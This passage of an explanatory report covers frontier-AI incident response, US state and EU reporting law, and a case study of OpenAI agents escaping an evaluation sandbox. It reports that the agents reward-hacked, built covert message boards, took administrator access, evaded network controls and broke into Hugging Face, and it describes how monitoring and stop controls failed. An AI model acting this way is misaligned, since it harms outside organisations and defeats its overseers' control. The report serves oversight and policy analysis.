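Developers can combine these measures. In the example, they might block the accounts that used the method and tighten the filters for all other users except approved biology laboratories, which would keep their existing access. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the corrections as a spectrum and adds that developers need thresholds for using them, supported by continuous logging and monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* proposes automating some containment measures, such as isolating a compromised access point or restoring a saved version of the model known to be safe.

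OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly return to an earlier model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use. Within the previous year, it had returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model excessively flattering. But an earlier version helps only if it lacks the flaw. If both versions rely on the same filters, a bypass may work on both, so O'Brien and colleagues also allow for withdrawing previous versions.

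A complete shutdown can itself do harm. It breaks the products that customers have built on the model, which in some industries could lead to deaths. It also sends customers to competitors, who may be less careful. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products.

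Exempting important customers reduces this cost, but it is not always safe. In one of the paper's fictional cases, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters, and the company considers keeping the service running for approved customers. Because the attackers could break into the approved accounts, the company withdraws the model entirely and helps safety-critical customers switch to simpler systems or human operators.

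The plan also has to establish who can order these measures. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions where a failure spreads quickly or where the company wants to be sure it will keep to a threshold it has set. They suggest that people be able to intervene where the monitoring misses something or the choice needs careful thought. For experiments, OpenAI has given this power to the staff it pages, and it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if those staff don't respond. Its later Control Room system can also stop research jobs.

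The published descriptions are much less clear about models already on sale. OpenAI's governance framework describes response teams that "take action to mitigate and contain incidents", but does not specify whether they can withdraw a model without an executive's approval. Anthropic has "a range of rapid response options with different tradeoffs" for jailbreaks, but its summary does not list them. SB 53 does not require developers to have a shutdown capability, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026).

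Companies have a good reason to keep parts of these plans secret, because attackers who knew exactly what triggers a restriction could try to stay just below the threshold. But a developer would take little risk by publishing who has the authority to shut a model down.

### Finding the cause and fixing it

OpenAI's investigations establish an incident's root cause, scope and impact. In the example, the dangerous answer could have several causes. The filter may never have learned to recognise that kind of request, which retraining would solve. Retraining would not help if someone had forgotten to switch the filter on in one product, or if an attacker had stolen the account of a customer who is exempt from it, as some of Anthropic's vetted users are.

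To establish the scope, staff search old records for other people who used the method. They can't search records the company has deleted, so its rules on deleting user data limit what they can find. In its template, METR also asks for data on near misses, cases where harm almost happened, because a developer that studies only successful attacks may not fix a weakness until it has caused harm.

The longer-term fix should cover variations on the bypass as well as the method the researcher reported. The developer can train the filter on many such variations, check that it still permits ordinary biology questions, and test any other models that use it. In the fictional case that ends in a withdrawal, the company restores its model only after testing the repair, possibly with outsiders who certify the result. In the case of the raised prompt limit, the company needs several months before it can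 lift the temporary restriction.

OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished work. O'Brien and colleagues treat a post-incident review as a standard part of recovery. OpenAI's wording allows it to skip the review when nobody was harmed, even though the company could learn from a bypass reported before anyone misused it.

After a serious incident, the developer should also reconsider its decision to release the model. Under METR's template, it would update its report on the model, and review the whole framework if the incident suggests that a model's risk is unacceptable. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if a serious incident or anything else materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. If the company in the example released its model because it considered its filters reliable, it has to fix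 the hole and also explain why the filters missed the problem and whether it still trusts them.

### Reporting outside the company

OpenAI checks whether the law or a voluntary commitment calls for a report, then collects the relevant facts for the authorities. METR's template, following the EU's Code of Practice, lists nine things to track. The first report to the authorities contains seven of them:

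- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence that the model caused the incident
- what the developer has done or will do about it
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The developer can leave the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring for a later report, so it should send the first report even if its investigation is unfinished. The deadline for the first report depends on the kind of harm. Under the template, the developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps its records for at least five years.

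Other developers may need a warning too, since a method that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that the details of how they use the agreement were unclear. Customers need to know which functions will stop working and for how long. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer contact safety-critical customers first.

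Public disclosure is harder to time. A developer that publishes the details before repairing the safeguards shows attackers what to try, but if it never publishes anything, outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards deserved their trust. A reasonable compromise is to announce quickly that a problem exists and publish a fuller account after the repair, without instructions for repeating the bypass. The law may leave this choice to the developer, because a bypass that nobody has used to cause harm may not count as a reportable incident.

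## What incident reports the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. Apart from one provision on deceptive models, both definitions require that harm has already occurred, so neither law requires a developer to report a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm. The EU's broader rules consist of the binding AI Act and a Code of Practice that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

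### Who has to comply

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a large one must publish a framework. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that conceals an incident risks much less.

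New York's law uses the same thresholds and covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed a first version in December 2025 and signed the amendments she had negotiated on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the act's main provisions with text that closely follows California's law.

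The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue threshold. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code turns the Act's brief duties into detailed commitments, but only for companies that sign it. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only this chapter.

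### What a developer must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the response to critical safety incidents. The framework must also address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

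The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and may include them in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is harder to satisfy with generalities. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their main owners and gives three contacts for the authorities, and they must renew it every two years.

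Neither state sets a minimum standard of safety. A developer could choose a very high capability threshold and still comply, as long as it described the threshold and kept to it. The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the European Commission can judge whether they have done enough. However, the EU requires less public disclosure than the states do. A signatory sends its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but needs to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

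### Which events are reportable

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Stolen or altered weights: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control: a model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

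A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

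Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. The developer has to judge whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and two companies acting in good faith could judge the same event differently.

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also depends on harm, but the harm can be much smaller. It covers a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the theft of model weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out. Signatories must also report when they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model led to the harm.

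### Deadlines and contents

| Law | Event | First report due | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred or has facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
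| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
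| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
| EU Code | Follow-up while the incident is unresolved | At least every 4 weeks | Same |
| EU Code | Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved | Same |

New York's deadline is stricter relative to California's than it first appears, because the reporting period can start earlier. California's period begins when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating. New York's period begins once the company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its lawyers have not reached a conclusion.

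California and New York each require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. A Californian official could therefore learn of an incident without learning why it happened or whether the developer had fixed the problem. The Code lists nine items, which METR copied into its template, including the root cause and what the developer has done in response.

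Both states can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. Developers that use this option would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. There is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

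California's provision on weights applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The provision on loss of control also requires an injury. The deception provision doesn't apply because the intruder, not the model, defeated the company's defences.

SB 53's provision on catastrophes does not cover the theft. The loss would have to arise from something the model did, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or an escape, and here a person broke in. SB 53 does count intangible property, and the weights might be worth more than $1 billion, but the company still has its own copy, and the law excludes any fall in the value of its shares. The company therefore has no duty to report the theft to California.

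The 24-hour rule does not cover the theft either, because it applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk, and the theft is not yet a critical safety incident. Read literally, the rule would not apply even if the company learned that the thief was planning an attack.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which includes thefts of weights that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, and creates no duty for the company. A protected employee who reasonably believes that the theft creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe can tell the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

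New York uses the same definition, so the result there is the same. But the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office might be able to cover some of these cases by regulation.

In the EU, the company has to report the theft by 6 March. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", which is hard to establish for stolen weights because the company can never be sure that it has recovered every copy. A company that had not signed the Code could more easily dispute that it had to report, because the Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Its duty to report would depend on whether the theft amounted to serious harm to property.

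Now suppose that on 1 April criminals use the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer connects the death to the theft on 3 April. It must report to New York by 6 April, to the EU by 13 April under the separate deadline for deaths, and to California by 18 April. The AI Office would have known about the theft for almost four weeks before the attack, but the two states might not hear of it until after the death, which an earlier warning could have helped to prevent.

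If the model itself copied out its weights by deceiving the company's monitoring, California and New York would probably require a report even without any injury, as long as the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Requiring reports only when an incident causes actual injury spares officials from sorting through thousands of minor failures, but that is a weak reason to exclude the theft of a frontier model's weights. Such thefts should be rare, and a developer cannot reverse them.

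### Penalties and cautious wording

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum would be $300 million.

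In both states, a large developer can be fined for failing to report an incident or for failing to follow its own framework. The second penalty gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises to respond to severe alerts within 30 minutes and another promises a "timely" response. If both take 40 minutes, only the first has clearly broken the law. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaching a framework.

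Anthropic and OpenAI have separate compliance frameworks, which reduces this risk for promises made only in their voluntary policies. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance framework. A company could therefore be liable if it secretly stopped following its voluntary policy while still advertising it.

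### Trust but verify

The main argument for this kind of law is that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and makes them disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

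Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and accept that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. Their experience makes the report well informed, but some now work for organisations with a stake in the outcome.

Critics doubt that the law discloses enough to serve this purpose. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services will send the Legislature and the governor an annual report that can contain only anonymised and aggregated information. This secrecy keeps details from attackers and may lead companies to write more frankly than they would in public. But customers and researchers will not be able to tell from aggregated figures which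 developer's safeguards failed.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempting assessments of internal models from public disclosure. The last change now looks unwise, since many of the failures that developers disclosed in 2026 involved models still in testing.

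The disclosure model depends on officials receiving reports they can learn from. California and New York require most reports only after an injury, which excludes many of the near misses that would teach officials the most. A company's framework may require it to investigate near misses, but the company does not have to share what it finds.

### What governments have done so far

California has opened an online portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state's first annual report is due in 2027, and New York's in 2028. In the EU, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Illinois has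 also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's most forceful action over AI incidents so far relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other events. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state wants a court order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

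California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. If the allegation is right, the attorney general obtained the number by investigating the company, and the lawsuit then made it public.

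OpenAI had called for a stronger law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The quoted proposal would cover events in which nobody is injured, but it would not by itself require developers to report them to the state.

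Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules, two years after vetoing a tougher law. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency.

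CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes further proposals to cut California's 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, require reports of more kinds of incident, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Most of these changes need new legislation. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and a co-author of the Carnegie report, welcomed the recommendations' emphasis on independent evaluation.

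The wider definition of an incident matters more than the 48-hour deadline. The deadline would be shorter than New York's, but under the current definition a developer whose weights were stolen without causing injury would not have to report the theft at all.

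## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but its staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the seven weeks before the breach without recognising how serious it was.

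OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains most of the dates needed to follow the response:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
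| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

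### Three missed warnings

The agents that the OpenAI team noticed in May were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They also found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and get around the network's restrictions. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

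OpenAI had therefore detected the problem two weeks before the breach but ranked it too low. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like part of the test. A company that runs such tests needs to decide in advance which targets are off limits, because its staff cannot tell from the usual signs of an intrusion whether a model has attacked one of them.

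OpenAI responded more firmly on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service. Staff found that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. It also reported a flaw to the software's maker. But OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

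The responders had repaired the service without finding out why the agents were attacking it. Companies usually find the cause before restoring normal operation. OpenAI staff had some of the necessary information, having identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of the response did not have it.

### Why Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun to reconstruct it with open-source models before the two companies compared findings. OpenAI's chronology lists no internal alert from the three days of the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

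OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' chains of thought, but it did not run on the evaluations involved in the breach. The company had concentrated monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were large training runs and the coding agents its employees used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

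OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models often described their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after using what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

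OpenAI finally discovered the breach while investigating an alert about something else. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research network, where agents were attacking the company's infrastructure. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation, so it might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

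### Nine days to shut everything down

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of a server outside their container. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts would have required a much faster decision.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment involved.

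Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and those derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. A day later it found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. This suggests OpenAI did not have a complete list of where these models were in use. No customers depended on the main model, so OpenAI had none of the usual reasons to hesitate.

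### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. This was much faster than the 15 days California allows for reporting critical safety incidents, though that deadline may not have applied. Nobody was injured, so the most relevant category would have been deception by a model. The technical report describes attempts by the models to trick the automated systems that graded their work, but little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law did not require a report.

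In its first statement, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, but the statement did not mention the earlier alerts, and a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had discovered the breach on its own. OpenAI also called the main model "pre-release", but clarified a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release.

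In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". It did dwell on how capable the models were, but OpenAI published it one day after making the connection and labelled the findings preliminary. Waiting longer would have left other companies without a warning.

Pressure on OpenAI for a fuller account grew within days. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions on 23 July because the investigation was ongoing, and that the company promised a technical report the next day without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million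 of computing power to help build cyber defences. OpenAI presented a timeline at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the technical report three weeks later.

OpenAI's 37-page technical report is unusually detailed and includes the warnings that the company missed. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

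OpenAI also arranged an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, whose published findings run to 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but excludes all three earlier warnings and everything OpenAI did from 19 July onwards. The review therefore provides good evidence about the models' behaviour but little about the incident response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The security experts IANS consulted thought OpenAI had left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

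The known scope of the incident also grew. In late July, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. By October, after a broad review of its models' activity, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This does not contradict OpenAI's July statement that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, but it shows that a company can still have much to learn about an incident when it first discloses it.

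### The root cause

To pass the test, the agents looked for the answers to ExploitGym tasks instead of solving them as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of those may be impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

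Many of them already had the answer. They kept going because they had read in public material about ExploitGym that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Training had made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems, and that some were rewarded for work they completed this way. The agents had also learned to communicate through unofficial channels, probably because OpenAI trained its models to cooperate on other tasks. Once agents with separate tasks could exchange messages, they began to adopt one another's goals.

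An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But excerpts that OpenAI published a month later show that at least some of the models recognised the boundary, though the group still crossed it. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and still considered going on, while others called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

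OpenAI's investigation addresses these questions about the models more fully than it addresses the actions of staff. The report doesn't explain why the staff on call thought it safe to continue on 27 June, or why the observation from May did not reach the leaders who needed it. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings.

### Why the capability thresholds did not prevent it

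The Preparedness Framework focuses mainly on decisions about releasing models, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Only a few employees used it, for research. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, but in the evaluation it ran without the safeguards in the customer versions.

OpenAI had a sound reason to remove those safeguards, since a model that refuses to attack anything looks less capable than it is. But the developer then has to run a potentially dangerous model with the fewest restrictions before knowing how dangerous it is. The test environment's isolation has to make up for the missing safeguards, and it failed to do so in July.

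The safeguards might have made a large difference. In an evaluation that OpenAI created after the breach, adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also tested a second model, which reviews risky actions, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of those actions. These are OpenAI's own experiments, and the company described similar results for its coding product as preliminary. The results still suggest that a developer can measure a model's ability to attack while giving it firm instructions about which systems to leave alone.

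A threshold for a single model may also understate what many copies can do together. OpenAI found that the message board let agents in separate evaluations combine their discoveries and computing power, and so achieve far more than any one of them might have alone. An assessment of a single agent would have missed this.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this view. It describes agents that successfully attacked hardened production systems without human direction, which is close to the framework's definition of Critical. In September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated at that level. If OpenAI had recognised the capability before July, the framework would have required it to halt development until it had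 specified suitable protections. However, OpenAI discovers such capabilities mainly through evaluations like the one that went wrong.

### What OpenAI changed, and the cost

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this second pause covered only some aspects of training, and that smaller runs and evaluations were continuing when OpenAI announced it on 18 August.

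The pause gave OpenAI time to extend its monitoring. Since August, OpenAI has required the new system for every reinforcement learning run or evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text. If they detect something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions as a whole.

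According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. If the monitored work used 1,000 of 10,000 processors, the monitoring would need about 200 more, or 2% of the total, so The Next Web's description of "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement. The share varies a great deal between kinds of work. Even so, a developer in a close race has a strong reason to save that computing power, so OpenAI's decision to make the monitoring compulsory is significant.

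OpenAI also redesigned its test environments. It moved risky code into stronger sandboxes and removed or restricted the shared services that agents had used to escape. It said that two separate layers of network controls would protect high-risk work. In training, it began rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

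The changes to incident response deal most directly with the mistakes of June and July. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a trigger, so under these rules the message board alone should have been enough to require escalation on 27 June.

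OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were both a reaction to the breach and part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. This claim is credible because the Astra results had come in by then. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

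### The escape of 20 September

The new controls failed in part within a month of the technical report. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent tested the connection by asking about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task.

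The harm was slight compared with July. The published account mentions no break-in at another company, and this time OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged. But the run did not stop automatically as intended, and the staff who were meant to be the backup were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert belonged to the most severe class, they also missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failure of the kill switch in its headline, but only the automatic stop failed, and the manual one worked when staff eventually used it.

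OpenAI acknowledged that it had assumed in its safety case for the run that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second appears to have held, although detection is of limited use if nobody stops the model. The agent behaved this way even though training already penalised it, so OpenAI could not attribute the event to a badly designed reward, as it partly could in July. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

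OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites during the summer. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the gap in the network filtering. Both the disclosure and the gap may have contributed.

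Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. The wider pause covered only about the last six of those days, so OpenAI apparently let other work with its most capable models continue for several days after it knew about the escape. It handled the restart better than it had in July, when it fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed within two days. In September, it added blocking controls at two independent layers and had teams of AI agents search for other ways out before training resumed.

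Those agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The same three kinds of failure had made the July breach possible, and they were still present after two months of work on the defences. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws before it resumed training without live internet access. The search also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

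By November, OpenAI had its central stop control, Control Room. Raj said it cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, a figure that comes from OpenAI. This control addresses the failure of the automatic stop in September. It would have made less difference in the summer, when the delays arose before anyone gave an order. How much the 35-second cutoff helps therefore depends on whether the monitors detect a dangerous action and trigger the stop themselves.

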